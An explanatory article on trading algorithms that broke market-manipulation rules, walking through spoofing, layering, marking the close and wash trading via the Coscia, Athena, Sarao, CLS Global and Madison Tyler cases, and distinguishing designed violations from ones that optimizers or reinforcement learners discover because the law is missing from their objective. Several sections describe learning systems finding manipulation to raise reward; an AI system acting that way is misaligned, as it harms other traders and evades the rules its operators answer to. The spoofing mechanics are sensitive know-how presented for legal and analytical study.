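# Trading algorithms that broke market rules: which violations were designed, and which arose from optimization

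## How do trading algorithms work, and which rules can they break?

A trading algorithm is a computer program that determines some part of an order to buy or sell a share, a futures contract or another financial instrument: whether to place the order, when, at what price, for what quantity, or how to handle it once it is placed. Banks, funds, brokers and specialist trading firms all use them. Guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), treats professional trading without algorithms as an exception today.

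Some trading programs only carry out a decision that a person has already made. For example, when a pension fund wants to sell a million shares, the program splits the sale into small orders to avoid driving the price down. Other programs make the trading decision as well. In both cases, the people who build the program want it to maximize some quantity, called its objective, such as profit minus a penalty for risk, or the average price of those million shares. The firm must also obey the law on market manipulation, but that law rarely appears in the objective or in the program's instructions. When it is missing from both, it is an unstated rule for the program, even though it is written in statute.

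When a program breaks such a rule, a person may have coded it to do so, or the violation may have arisen as the program optimized its objective, without anyone asking for it. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how a market matches orders.

### The order book

Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of unfilled buy and sell orders ranked by price and then by arrival time. Here is a small one for an imaginary share whose price moves in steps of one cent.

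| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.03 | 400 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 300 |
| Sell | $10.01 | 200 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 200 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 300 |
| Buy | $9.98 | 400 |

Every line consists of limit orders, which are orders to trade at a stated price or better. They wait in the book until someone trades against them or their owner cancels them. The highest buying price, $10.00, is the best bid, and the lowest selling price, $10.01, is the best ask. A trader who wants to trade immediately sends a market order instead, which executes at the best prices available. A market order to buy 300 shares would buy 200 at $10.01 and 100 at $10.02, and the best ask would then be $10.02. A new limit order to buy at $10.00 queues behind the 200 shares already waiting at that price.

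A market maker offers to buy and sell the same share and earns the difference between the two prices. If she buys 100 shares at $10.00 and sells them at $10.01, she makes one dollar. If the price drops to $9.95 before she can sell, she loses five dollars. She therefore withdraws and replaces her quotes whenever the order book changes. Other market makers do the same, so cancellation on a huge scale is normal. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, measured order traffic in six shares on Nasdaq in April 2023. When Apple's order book was roughly in balance, traders posted about seven new buy orders a second and cancelled about six. A high cancellation rate alone is therefore very little evidence that a trader broke a rule.

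### Why a large order changes what others do

Suppose a trader wants to buy 100 shares at $10.00 rather than $10.01. Her limit order joins the queue, bringing the total at the best bid to 300 shares. She then posts a second order, to sell 1,800 shares at $10.01, that she does not want filled. The best ask now displays 2,000 shares.

A common summary of the tilt of a book is the volume imbalance, the difference between the quantities at the best bid and the best ask divided by their sum:

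ω = (V_bid − V_ask) / (V_bid + V_ask)

Before the large order it was (300 − 200) / 500 = 0.2. Afterwards it is (300 − 2,000) / 2,300, or about −0.74. García Arenas counts anything below −1/3 as sell-heavy and anything between −1/3 and 1/3 as neutral, so a single order has moved the book from neutral to strongly sell-heavy. Other traders see a big seller and suspect bad news. Those already thinking of selling hurry to sell at $10.00 while that price lasts, and their sales fill the trader's small order. She then cancels the 1,800 shares. She has saved only a dollar, but a program can repeat the sequence all day.

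The Nasdaq data fit this account. Market orders to sell Apple arrived 0.18 times a second when the book was neutral and 0.61 times when it was sell-heavy. The orders were smaller on average when the book was sell-heavy, so the volume of selling only about doubled. The chance that a buy order at the best bid would fill within one second rose from 15% to 22%. For Cisco, which traded less often, it rose from 1.5% to 4%.

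These figures describe an order book that could include both genuine and deceptive orders, so García Arenas's results do not isolate the effect of fake ones. A genuine tilt may also coincide with news that would have triggered the selling anyway. But a program that reads the tilt cannot distinguish genuine orders from fake ones when they appear, and many programs do read it. In 2022, the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, asked a group of high-frequency trading firms what inputs their models used. The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* lists order book imbalance among them, often in many versions at once, such as over the last one, ten and twenty microseconds. At the trial of Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the US ban on spoofing, other traders testified that his large orders had led them to trade, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

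### Three kinds of algorithm

The oldest kind of trading algorithm follows fixed instructions. In an example from the AFM, experienced traders agree that a price that has risen by more than 1% in ten seconds will probably keep rising, so the program buys whenever a price rises that fast. People chose the signal, the threshold and the action.

In the second kind, the instructions stay fixed, but some of the numbers in them come from past results. The program still buys when it predicts a higher price one second ahead, but it now makes that prediction using a statistical model with perhaps a thousand inputs, and a computer has fitted the model's weights to historical data. A firm can also tune a threshold by testing different values on last year's prices and keeping the one that earned the most. Nobody needs to understand why a given weight or threshold works.

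The third kind of algorithm learns what to do through reinforcement learning. The designer specifies a set of possible actions (such as posting a buy order at the fifth-best price, cancelling an order, or doing nothing) and a numerical reward, and the system tries the actions in a simulator or a real market. Actions followed by higher reward become more likely in similar circumstances. The designer knows the possible actions but doesn't know in advance which one the system will choose in a given state of the market.

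This last kind may be less common than readers expect. Among the firms in the 2022 survey, 80% to 100% of the algorithms for shares and futures had a machine-learned component, almost always a price prediction feeding a fixed instruction, but none used reinforcement learning. The survey covered a small sample of Dutch firms and is now four years old. AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), a survey of 323 institutions, lists proprietary traders (firms that trade with their own money) among the leading adopters of AI, which they use for price prediction and for "optimising trading strategies". The second phrase could mean either tuning parameters or full reinforcement learning.

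The objective sits in a different place in each kind. A program with fixed instructions may contain no such number at all: its authors had profit or cheap execution in mind and wrote the instructions accordingly. A tuned program has a measure of success that people or computers used in choosing its numbers, such as the error of its predictions or its profit on past data. A learning system has an explicit reward. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, rewarded a simulated trader with the gain or loss on each position it closed, less a small cost for every message to the exchange. García Arenas models a market maker who maximizes

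E[ u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + … ]

where E stands for the expected value, each u is the payoff from one step of trading, with a penalty for the risk of holding a large stock of shares, and δ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later payoffs count for less. No term in either formula refers to the law.

Designers leave market law out of an algorithm's objective mostly because profit is easy to compute after every trade and a breach of the law is not. Byrd describes spoofing as behavior for which there are examples "but no programmable definition". Many of the rules depend on intent and need interpretation, and penalties arrive years after training has ended. The offence also tends to lie in a sequence of actions rather than in any single one. In Byrd's example, a trader buys shares, posts three buy orders just below the best bid, sells the shares and cancels the three orders. This looks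 like spoofing because the three orders supported the price for the sale, but the same eight actions in a different sequence would not look suspicious. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas describe a similar difficulty in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*. Their market maker has no separate spoofing action that a designer could remove, but actions that are harmless on their own can amount to spoofing when taken in a particular sequence.

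The omission also has an organizational reason. The firms that spoke to the AFM tended to think that an algorithm should be judged by the orders it sends, however it produces them, and that monitoring those orders is enough. On that view, compliance belongs in a separate system that monitors the trading program. The omission is technically avoidable, though. Byrd also trained a model to recognize spoofing and used its output to reduce the reward.

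### The abuses

EUR-Lex (2021), the EU's law database, carries the consolidated version of the European Commission's catalogue of manipulative practices. The small book above can illustrate the five terms that matter most here.

Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so that others misread supply or demand. The order to sell 1,800 shares was a spoof. Layering spreads such orders over several prices. Splitting the 1,800 shares into three orders of 600, at $10.01, $10.02 and $10.03, would make the selling look like the work of several people.

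Marking the close means trading just before the market closes to move the official closing price. Funds value their holdings at that price, and many contracts settle on it. Where the last trade sets the close, a fund with a million shares could buy the 900 on offer in the final seconds, lift the price from $10.01 to $10.03, and add $20,000 to the paper value of its holding.

A self-match is a trade in which the same account is both buyer and seller. For example, a firm's buy order at $10.01 might match its own waiting order to sell 100 shares at that price. A self-match made on purpose to fake activity is a wash trade. Fifty such trades would add 5,000 shares to the day's reported volume without changing anyone's holdings.

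Other violations include quote stuffing, which floods the market with orders and cancellations to slow other traders down, and momentum ignition, which starts a price trend to trade against those who join it.

### Two legal standards

Under US law, spoofing requires intent. A 2010 amendment to the Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures markets, forbids bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Under the CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), the futures regulator's guidance on the amendment, recklessness is not enough, and a trader who cancels as part of a good-faith attempt to trade commits no offence. But a single order can be enough, a partial fill does not clear the trader, and the regulator need not prove any further intent to manipulate. Not all US market rules require intent. The same section of the Act also covers disorderly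 trading in the closing period, where recklessness is enough, and buying at a price above the lowest available offer, where the CFTC requires no proof of any state of mind.

European law defines market manipulation mainly by its effects. Under Article 12 of *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the Market Abuse Regulation, manipulation includes any order that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. The article expressly covers cancellations and algorithmic strategies, as well as trades at the close that are likely to mislead investors who rely on closing prices. A trader's only defence is to establish that the conduct had legitimate reasons and conformed with an accepted market practice. Intention still appears in the Commission's catalogue of examples, which describes layering in terms of orders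 "with no intention to be executed". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), an amendment of April 2026, keeps that wording, but the catalogue only illustrates the general test, which concerns the signal an order gives. The amendment also allows authorities to assess signs of manipulation over periods shorter than a trading session, a provision aimed particularly at algorithmic trading.

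### Four ways to break a rule

Suppose an exchange's records contain a self-match: one account bought 100 shares from itself at $10.01. Several quite different histories could lie behind it.

A trading account can end up trading with itself for several reasons. In a designed violation, people deliberately wrote or tuned the algorithm to commit the breach, perhaps because a manager wanted the share to look busy. In a by-product violation, the algorithms work as their authors meant, but strategies not aimed at the breach still produce it. For example, a firm may run a market-making program and a trend-following program on the same account, and the second may buy what the first is selling. In a learned violation, a learning algorithm finds the breach without anyone specifying it, because the breach raises the objective. A system trained to maximize profit may learn to trade with itself if the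 exchange's rebates exceed the fees. A software fault is an error that nobody wanted and the objective did not reward, such as when a programmer confuses "buy" with "sell" in one line of code and an order goes out on the wrong side.

Three questions separate these cases.

| | Did anyone specify the conduct? | Did the objective reward it? | Did the program run as meant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed violation | Yes | Usually, which is why someone specified it | Yes |
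| By-product violation | No | It rewarded the strategy, and the breach came along with it | Yes |
| Learned violation | No | Yes | Yes, including the training |
| Software fault | No | No | No |

The record of trades looks the same in all four. To answer the questions, an investigator needs the code, the messages between the people who commissioned it and, for a learning system, the reward and the training history. Even then, some cases are borderline. Suppose a quicker cancellation setting earns more because fewer of the large orders fill. The violation is designed if an employee notices this and keeps the setting for that reason, but learned if an automatic search picks the setting and nobody asks why it earns more. The two programs may be identical.

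Learning systems can also malfunction. García Arenas distinguishes manipulation that is the best strategy under the objective from odd behavior that appears when an algorithm fails to optimize. The odd behavior varies with the details of the algorithm. A half-trained system that posts and cancels large orders more or less at random may leave the same evidence as a spoofer, but it belongs with the software faults.

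The four kinds of violation support different conclusions. A designed violation is evidence about people, because the program did what its programmers told it to do, and a fast enough human trader might have done the same. Such cases bear on optimizers only indirectly, by showing that a certain kind of manipulation is profitable, so a system searching for profit could find it. Software faults can do great damage, and ESMA reviewed firms' automatic checks on orders after a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022, but a fault results from failed engineering rather than the pursuit of a goal. Only by-product and learned violations are direct evidence of what happens when a program competently pursues an objective that omits the rule. Learned violations are the stronger evidence, because in a by-product violation a person still chose the strategy, and only its conflict with the rule was unplanned.

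## Which cases show misconduct that people wrote into the code?

The strongest proof that people designed a violation is the programmer's testimony about what the customer ordered, as in the trial of futures trader Michael Coscia. In 2011 Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, from Jeremiah Park, and he ran them for about ten weeks starting that August. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017). In the opinion, Judge Kenneth Ripple describes one round of trading in copper futures order by order.

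### Coscia's decoys

The software placed a small order at the price Coscia wanted, then placed large orders on the other side of the order book until somebody filled the small one. In the copper round it did this twice, first to sell five contracts and then to buy five. The exchange quotes $3.2755 a pound as 32755, and the price moves in steps of 5, or $0.0005.

| | Small order | Large orders on the other side | Result |
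|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | Sell 5 contracts at 32755 | Buy at 32740, then 32745, then 32750 | Sold 5 at 32755 |
| Buying | Buy 5 contracts at 32750 | Sell 184 contracts in total, at 32770, then 32765 | Bought 5 at 32750 |

The software priced each set of large orders progressively closer to the small one, so other traders saw a rush of buyers and then, a fraction of a second later, a rush of sellers. Each round took about two-thirds of a second and earned one price step on five copper contracts of 25,000 pounds each, for a profit of $62.50. The software repeated the sequence tens of thousands of times, sending more than 450,000 large orders, and Coscia made $1.4 million.

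The software cancelled the large orders when any of three things happened: a time limit (usually a matter of milliseconds) ran out, someone filled part of the large orders, or someone completely filled the small order. The last condition is what one would expect of a decoy, which is no longer needed once the small order has traded. The partial-fill condition is more ambiguous. An honest market maker may also pull the rest of her quote after a partial fill, because the fill could mean that the price is about to move against her. Coscia offered roughly this explanation at trial, saying "there's less risk there". But his small orders had no such protection. When the CFTC's lawyers asked him about the difference in an earlier deposition, he replied that it was "just how it was programmed".

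Park's testimony makes an innocent explanation very hard to defend. He told the jury that Coscia wanted the programs to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted other traders' algorithms to react, and he designed the large orders to avoid being filled.

The trading records matched the specification. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of Coscia's small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. On the Intercontinental Exchange, he traded on about 52% of his 6,782 small orders and 0.5% of his 24,814 large ones. John Redman, a compliance director there, testified that traders normally use one order size with one cancellation rate, and that nobody else his team examined in that period had two sizes with such different rates. Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of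 large orders from other high-frequency traders.

Coscia argued that his orders were real. Anyone could have traded against them while they were open, a few people did, and at times they exposed him to as much as $50 million. His lawyers added that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders anyway, so his trading was not tangibly different from theirs. Judge Ripple replied that the statute depends on what the trader intends when he places the order. Some lawful orders, such as fill-or-kill orders, are cancelled automatically unless they are filled completely and at once, but the traders who send them want them filled. Ripple concluded that Coscia intended from the start to cancel the large orders every time.

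"Every time" is a strong reading, since the program did let a few large orders trade, but several kinds of evidence together support it. Ripple noted that no single item of evidence against Coscia necessarily proved spoofing, and he distinguished an earlier case in which a judge had refused to infer from cancellations alone that a trader never meant to trade. The fill rates show what Coscia's software did, the cancellation conditions show that it was built to do so, and Park's account explains the purpose.

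Coscia got the idea from watching the screen. He said in the deposition that he had noticed more trading when one side of the order book was larger than the other. He then paid for a program that could create this imbalance whenever he wanted. García Arenas later measured the same pattern in the Nasdaq data.

The trial court sentenced him to three years in prison and two years of supervised release. It used his profit as a stand-in for his victims' losses, because tracing thousands of anonymous trades was impractical. The losses that traders did describe varied widely. A witness from the trading firm Citadel reported losing $480 in 400 milliseconds, and one from XTX Markets put his firm's loss in the "low hundreds of thousands of dollars".

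### Athena's last two seconds

Athena Capital Research, a New York firm managing about $40 million, moved closing prices in 2009 with real purchases and sales rather than decoy orders. Its strategy at first resembled a service.

Nasdaq sets the official closing price of a share in an auction at 4:00 p.m. Investors who want that price send on-close orders in advance, and the buy and sell orders rarely match. Suppose investors have asked to buy 30,000 shares at the close and to sell 20,000. At 3:50 p.m. Nasdaq announces the imbalance of 10,000 to attract sellers. After an announcement like this, Athena's software immediately sent the auction a sell order that would execute only if an imbalance remained. It spent the next ten minutes buying shares in the ordinary market, which the firm called accumulation. If everything went to plan, Athena delivered the shares at the close and ended the day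 with no shares. Its profit per share was the closing price minus the average price it had paid.

Risk.net's *Athena price manipulation fine highlights risks of HFT* describes the underlying imbalance strategy as legal. Athena sold to investors who wanted to buy at the close, and took the risk that the price would move against it in the meantime.

Nasdaq fills on-close orders at a price near the last one in the ordinary market, so a trader who moves that last price also moves the auction price. For example, Athena might buy 4,000 shares at $10.00, then buy another 6,000 in a burst in the final two seconds, lifting the price to $10.04 and paying an average of $10.02 for those 6,000. If the auction then settles at $10.04, Athena has paid $100,120 for shares that it sells for $100,400, a profit of $280. If it had bought all 10,000 shares without moving the price from $10.00, it would have made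 nothing. A trader who pushes a price up by buying ordinarily pushes it back down by selling, but here Athena sells its entire holding at the inflated price to investors waiting in the auction.

Athena's staff called the buying right after the first announcement "Meat" and the last-second burst "Gravy", according to Themis Trading's *Athena* (2014), which quotes the order from the SEC, the US stock market regulator. The SEC found that the firm ran Gravy on almost every trading day from June to December 2009. In announcing the case, the SEC (2014) said Athena's trades made up more than 70% of Nasdaq's volume in the affected stocks in the seconds before the close. The Independent's *High-frequency traders get the gravy, investors eat their dust* (2014) reports that in November alone the firm applied the strategy to nearly 13,000 stocks, a count that must include the same stock on many different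 days.

The evidence of the managers' intentions is in their emails and one spreadsheet, which show people adjusting a strategy in response to its results. The published record contains nothing like Coscia's request for a decoy. Zero Hedge's *HFT Firm Athena Engaged In Massive Closing Price Manipulation, Called It "Gravy"* (2014), a hostile blog post, reproduces long passages of the order. In August 2008, employees compiled a spreadsheet of the price movements that an early version of Gravy had caused in each stock. That month an analyst reported to a manager that Gravy had made $5,300 on 33 stocks, and listed the largest move it had produced, 12 cents. In April 2009 another manager studied trades in which Gravy had done only about a quarter of the accumulation and had not moved the price. He wrote to his colleagues that they should "make sure we always do our gravy with enough size". Overall,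 Athena did nearly 60% of its accumulation in the last two seconds.

With larger bursts, Athena faced a more serious risk of being left holding shares overnight if other firms filled the imbalance first. Its staff called this being "stuck" in passages that the *Fordham Journal of Corporate & Financial Law* quotes. So the firm added further algorithms, called Collars, which gave its auction orders priority over competing ones. More than 98% of those orders then filled at least in part. An email that Themis Trading reproduces links the larger bursts to the more certain fills: the firm could risk "some aggressive gravy" if it had "a 100% chance of getting the fill".

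The SEC's account mostly supports the view that tuning turned a lawful strategy into manipulation, although the record has gaps. Buying late has an innocent explanation, since a trader who waits has a better idea of whether the imbalance will last. Athena said in its defence, in a statement carried by the trading site MQL5, that it had met an unprecedented demand for liquidity, meaning for someone willing to take the other side of a trade. The August 2008 spreadsheet shows that staff were measuring Gravy's effect on prices well before the period the SEC charged, so there may never have been a long innocent phase.

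The innocent explanation can't account for why Athena's managers were disappointed when their trades didn't move the price. A trader who only wanted 10,000 shares cheaply would be delighted by that, but by then the managers were trading in order to move the price. In another email, one of them complained that "the lack of the blast resulted in extremely poor prices", because the firm had given other traders all the shares they wanted "with no price impact at all".

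The managers were therefore doing by hand what an automatic parameter search does. They changed the share of trading that fell in the last two seconds, looked at the result, and kept the settings that were profitable. The violation still counts as designed because they knew why the larger share was profitable.

Athena's managers had the rule against marking the close in mind, although the algorithm's objective did not include it. They limited how far they pushed prices, because going too far created trading risks and might attract regulators. When Nasdaq sent an automated alert that it would report suspicious orders around the close, Athena's chief technology officer forwarded it to two managers with the comment "Let's make sure we don't kill the golden goose". According to Mayer Brown's *US SEC Brings First Enforcement Action For Market Manipulation Through High-Frequency Trading* (2014),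 the SEC found that Athena chose orders large enough to move the price and small enough to escape scrutiny.

Athena settled in October 2014, paying $1 million and accepting a censure without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was modest for a firm that, according to The Independent, had once lost $2 million to $3 million in a day when the strategy went wrong.

Because Athena settled, no court tested whether genuine trades become manipulation when the trader wants them to move a price. White & Case's *SEC Announces First-Ever Market Manipulation Case Against High-Frequency Trading Firm* (2014) sets out the argument that they do. Courts had described manipulation under the securities laws as sending a false pricing signal to people who believe that market forces set the price, and investors at the Nasdaq close believed that. But in 2018 a court rejected the CFTC's case against the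 trading firm DRW, which also concerned real orders that the agency considered manipulative. Fletcher's *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* (2019) explains that the court would not accept a theory based on the trader's intent without further proof that the price was artificial. DRW was a futures case under a different statute, so it doesn't show that Athena would have won. The SEC also had evidence of the trades' effects, including Athena's own spreadsheet of price movements. Still, the Athena findings are the SEC's version of events and were never tested at trial, as Park's testimony was in Coscia's case.

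### Sarao's software and the man who built it

Coscia's programmer was a witness for the prosecution. In the case of Navinder Sarao, prosecutors charged the programmer.

US prosecutors accused Sarao, who traded futures on the S&P 500 share index, of using a customized program to place several very large sell orders a few price steps above the best ask. The program moved the orders with the market so that they stayed visible to other traders but were unlikely to fill. He ran it on May 6, 2010, the day of the "flash crash", when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. How much he contributed to the crash remains disputed.

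As with Coscia, the evidence against Sarao included his requests for software. He had asked a software company for a function that would cancel an order if the market came close to its price. A trader who wants to sell at a given price has little use for a function that withdraws the offer as buyers approach. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and agreed to forfeit about $12.8 million. After he cooperated with prosecutors, a judge in Chicago sentenced him in 2020 to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement.

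Jitesh Thakkar, who ran a Chicago software firm called Edge Financial Technologies, had built a later program for Sarao. Its most important feature kept an order at the back of the queue. Enlarging an order makes it lose its place, so whenever somebody joined the queue behind Sarao's order, the program changed the order's size slightly to send it to the back again. Other traders could still see the full quantity, but the order had the smallest possible chance of trading.

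In 2018 prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting Sarao's spoofing. They had to prove an agreement for the conspiracy charge, and for aiding and abetting, that Thakkar knew Sarao was spoofing and meant to help. Building a tool that turned out to be useful for spoofing would not be enough for either charge. Sarao testified for the prosecution at the 2019 trial, but the judge found insufficient evidence of an agreement and acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy. The jury could not reach a verdict on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them within weeks. Edge later paid $72,600 to settle a CFTC civil case.

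The two programmers built similar products, which made large orders conspicuous and hard to fill. Thakkar's back-of-the-queue function was arguably the more suspicious, since it is hard to think of an honest reason for wanting an order filled last. The cases differed in the evidence of what the customers had said. Coscia told Park that he wanted a decoy, but prosecutors could not prove that Thakkar knew Sarao's orders were decoys, and the function alone didn't persuade the jury. A specification that is good evidence against the trader who wrote it can therefore be weak evidence against the programmer who implemented it.

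### Fake volume as a product

With some sellers of trading software, there is no need to infer that the misconduct was designed. In October 2024 US authorities revealed that the FBI had created a crypto token, NexFundAI, and sought firms to trade it. Issuers of small tokens often hire "market makers" because exchanges and investors take heavy trading as a sign of real interest. Several of these firms generated the trading themselves, using bots that traded between accounts the firms controlled.

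One of them was CLS Global, a company registered in the United Arab Emirates. On a video call with the supposed issuers, an employee explained that the firm's algorithm traded with itself from many wallets, which made the activity hard to trace. He acknowledged that this was wash trading. CLS then provided the service for NexFundAI. It pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiracy to commit market manipulation and to wire fraud, gave up $428,059, and accepted a ban from crypto markets open to US investors during three years of probation.

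Coscia and Athena deceived other traders as a means to profit. CLS's customers paid for the false volume itself, so the bots were built to produce it and could not have done their job lawfully.

### People in place of an optimizer

Coscia, Sarao and Athena's managers each decided to build or enlarge a program to exploit a profitable pattern. Their cases don't show how hard it would be for a profit-maximizing system to find spoofing or marking the close by itself. Coscia had worked out himself that a large order on one side helps to fill a small order on the other, and Park coded the conditions for cancelling the large order quickly, so the program didn't have to discover either step.

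Of these cases, Athena's scheme would have been the easiest for a machine to discover. The managers were adjusting essentially one number, the amount of trading to leave for the last two seconds, and could use each day's profit to judge whether they had improved it. An automatic tuner would have had the same reason to raise that number, but it would not have accounted for the risk of an investigation, as the managers did, unless someone had added that risk to its objective. It might have settled on larger bursts of trading than Athena used, limited only by the cost of the shares and the risk of getting stuck with an unwanted position.

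These cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because they led to charges or settlements largely through what people had said or written. Fletcher (2021) argues in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* that the intent of the human behind an algorithm can be nearly impossible to determine except in the most egregious cases. Firms have also had reason to become more careful. Within days of the Athena settlement, Mayer Brown advised high-frequency traders to make sure that their trading patterns did not resemble manipulation and, ideally, to document the non-manipulative reasons for them. The SEC would have had a much weaker case against the same burst of buying at 3:59:58 if the firm's staff had never discussed its effect on the price.

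## Which violations were by-products of a strategy that was lawful in itself?

In 2010 the French markets regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), was investigating a trader it suspected of layering. Its staff noticed that another firm in the same order books, Madison Tyler Europe, sent huge numbers of orders and traded on very few of them. The AMF investigated the firm separately and in December 2015 fined it €5 million for market manipulation and for breaking the exchange's rules. But it did not object to the firm's strategy, and it did not try to prove that anyone had meant to deceive other traders.

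By then the firm had merged into a larger group and become Virtu Financial Europe. When the trading took place in 2009, it consisted of about a dozen people in London trading the company's own money. The firm gave investigators its main algorithm, Soap, and according to the AMF's *Décision de la Commission des sanctions à l’égard des sociétés Euronext Paris*, the two sides agreed on how it worked, so there is no need to guess its purpose from the trades.

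### How Soap made money

The firm was connected to five trading venues: Euronext Paris, the largest, and its rivals BATS, Chi-X, Turquoise and Nasdaq Europe. The same French share could have a slightly different price on each, and Soap earned the difference.

Suppose the best bid anywhere for a share is an order on Euronext to buy 200 shares at €40.00. The AMF called this the "support" order, because everything else rested on it. Soap then went through five steps:

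1. It detected the support order.
2. It posted an order to buy 200 shares at €39.99 on each of the other four venues.
3. It waited for a seller on one of them, say Chi-X, to accept €39.99.
4. It immediately sold the 200 shares to the buyer on Euronext at €40.00.
5. It cancelled the three orders that had not traded.

The profit is €2, before fees. The same sequence worked in reverse when the support order was an offer to sell. Soap's real orders were for 100 to 400 shares. Two-thirds of its round trips took less than ten milliseconds, and 89.1% of them made money.

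This is arbitrage, which means buying something in one market and selling it at a higher price in another. The seller on Chi-X gets a better price than Chi-X would otherwise have offered. Selling directly on Euronext would have brought an even better price, but not every trader was connected to every venue.

### Why it had to keep cancelling

Soap's profit depended on the Euronext buyer still being there at step 4. If he withdraws and the next-best bid on any venue is €39.98, Soap's four orders at €39.99 become the best bids in the market. If sellers then fill all four, Soap owns 800 shares that it can sell for €39.98 at most. It loses at least €8, which cancels the profit from four successful trades. The firm therefore wanted its orders in the market only while it was certain it could resell the shares. Whenever the support order changed, Soap cancelled all four orders or moved them to match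 the new best price.

Each time the best bid changes, Soap cancels four orders and posts four new ones, which takes eight messages. If the bid changes thirty times before a seller arrives, Soap has sent 240 messages without trading. When one order trades, Soap cancels the other three, because the buyer on Euronext wants only 200 shares and a second purchase would leave Soap with stock it can't resell. Soap also worked on both sides of the book at once, could follow several support orders at the same time, and had risk controls that triggered further cancellations.

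Soap did not depend on anyone else misreading the market. Its cancellations were meant to avoid losses on a strategy with a margin of about a cent. A version that cancelled more slowly would have lost money more often.

The AMF studied 27 shares in the CAC 40, the main French share index, over 32 trading days from 21 July to 2 September 2009. In that time the firm sent 313.8 million messages (new orders, changes and cancellations).

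| Venue | Firm's share of all messages | Firm's share of volume traded | Firm's messages per trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euronext Paris | 62.7% | 2% | 251 |
| BATS | 63.6% | 8.6% | 398 |
| Turquoise | 50.9% | 6.8% | 328 |
| Chi-X | 33.9% | 6.5% | 135 |

In its English summary, the AMF (2015) described the 2% as a share of trades, but the full decision shows it is a share of volume. Madison Tyler made about 7% of the trades on Euronext Paris by number. Other traders there averaged 11.7 messages per trade. The next most active trader sent less than a tenth as many messages as Madison Tyler but traded more than four times the value.

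On Euronext Paris alone, the firm averaged about four messages a second for each share, all day, for more than six weeks. Its profit on all five venues was €782,000, or a quarter of a cent per message.

On Euronext Paris, 66% of the orders lasted less than a second, 25% less than ten milliseconds and 9% less than two milliseconds. The firm sent 99.1% of the orders in that market that lasted under two milliseconds, and the next most active trader sent none.

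### What the AMF objected to

French law at the time already used an effects standard. The AMF relied on several effects of Soap's trading, some more convincing than others.

The best-supported example involves a reporting delay. Euronext confirmed each trader's own orders to that trader up to five milliseconds before it reported them to everyone else. When Soap cancelled an order within two milliseconds, other traders saw the order only after it was gone, so the order book on their screens was wrong. The AMF counted 5.5 million such orders.

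The AMF also objected that Soap displayed orders for more shares than Virtu wanted to trade. In the example above, it displays orders to buy 800 shares across four venues when Virtu wants only 200. Virtu replied that when it placed each order, it intended that order to trade. The AMF answered that, by Virtu's own account of the algorithm, three of every four orders were never going to trade, even though Virtu could not know in advance which three.

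Both descriptions are accurate, and the dispute is over whether to count the orders separately or together. Each order was genuine, since Soap stood to profit from a fill on any of the four, but together they overstated demand by a factor of four. Virtu seems to have the stronger argument about intent and the AMF the stronger one about effects, and under French law the effects were enough to establish a violation.

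The claim that all this activity could create a false impression of strong buying or selling is a weaker part of the case. Across the 27 shares, the firm's orders made up 26.8% of the volume at the five best buying prices on Euronext Paris and 26.6% at the five best selling prices. On average, then, Soap did not skew the order book toward buying or selling. This doesn't rule out a false impression, because a six-week average doesn't show what happened in any given millisecond. Coscia's decoys, which alternated between buying and selling, might have averaged out too. But the AMF named no trader who had bought or sold by mistake because of Soap, whereas several testified against Coscia. The AMF didn't need to name one, because it only had to show that the signal was likely to mislead.

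Two of the AMF's observations suggest that Soap did not always work as intended. Because Euronext's confirmations and its general data feed were not synchronized, Soap could mistake its own orders for someone else's. It then reacted to them with a burst of new orders and cancellations when nothing in the market had changed. This looks more like a software fault than a by-product of arbitrage. The AMF found it in one share, EDF, on the one day it examined in detail, and inferred that it had also happened elsewhere, but could not tell how often.

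Soap was also easy for spoofers to fool. When another trader posted decoys at the best price, Soap treated them as a support order and posted matching orders on four other venues, so a decoy on one exchange looked like demand on five. Nobody at Madison Tyler gained from this, and the firm risked a loss each time, but its lawful program was amplifying someone else's designed violation.

The AMF also found that the firm had secured a dominant position and created unfair conditions for other traders. They had to process a flood of messages without knowing that most came from one source, while Soap could identify its own messages. Soap also received notice of changes to its own orders milliseconds before its competitors did, and could reposition itself before they knew of the changes.

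### Virtu's defence

Virtu argued that its arbitrage was legitimate, that it did not intend to manipulate the market, and that it could not have foreseen that the AMF would treat this conduct as manipulation. The AMF rejected all three arguments. A legitimate reason could excuse misleading orders only if they also conformed to an accepted market practice on a list the AMF publishes, and Soap's trading matched none of the listed practices. Intent was irrelevant to the offence. On foreseeability, the AMF replied that lawmakers had deliberately written the definition of manipulation to cover new kinds of conduct.

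The list makes the defence very narrow. Trading firms routinely arbitrage between venues, and the AMF said that neither arbitrage nor Soap's strategy was against the rules in principle. But once the AMF had found that the orders were misleading, the firm could not defend itself by showing an honest commercial reason for sending them.

Virtu also said it had saved other investors €2.5 million through better prices. The AMF observed that Virtu had not shown how it calculated the figure. The AMF accepted that Soap moved liquidity from one venue to another, which benefited traders who couldn't reach both, but it did not accept that Soap added liquidity. Each trade on Chi-X used up an order that someone else had already placed on Euronext.

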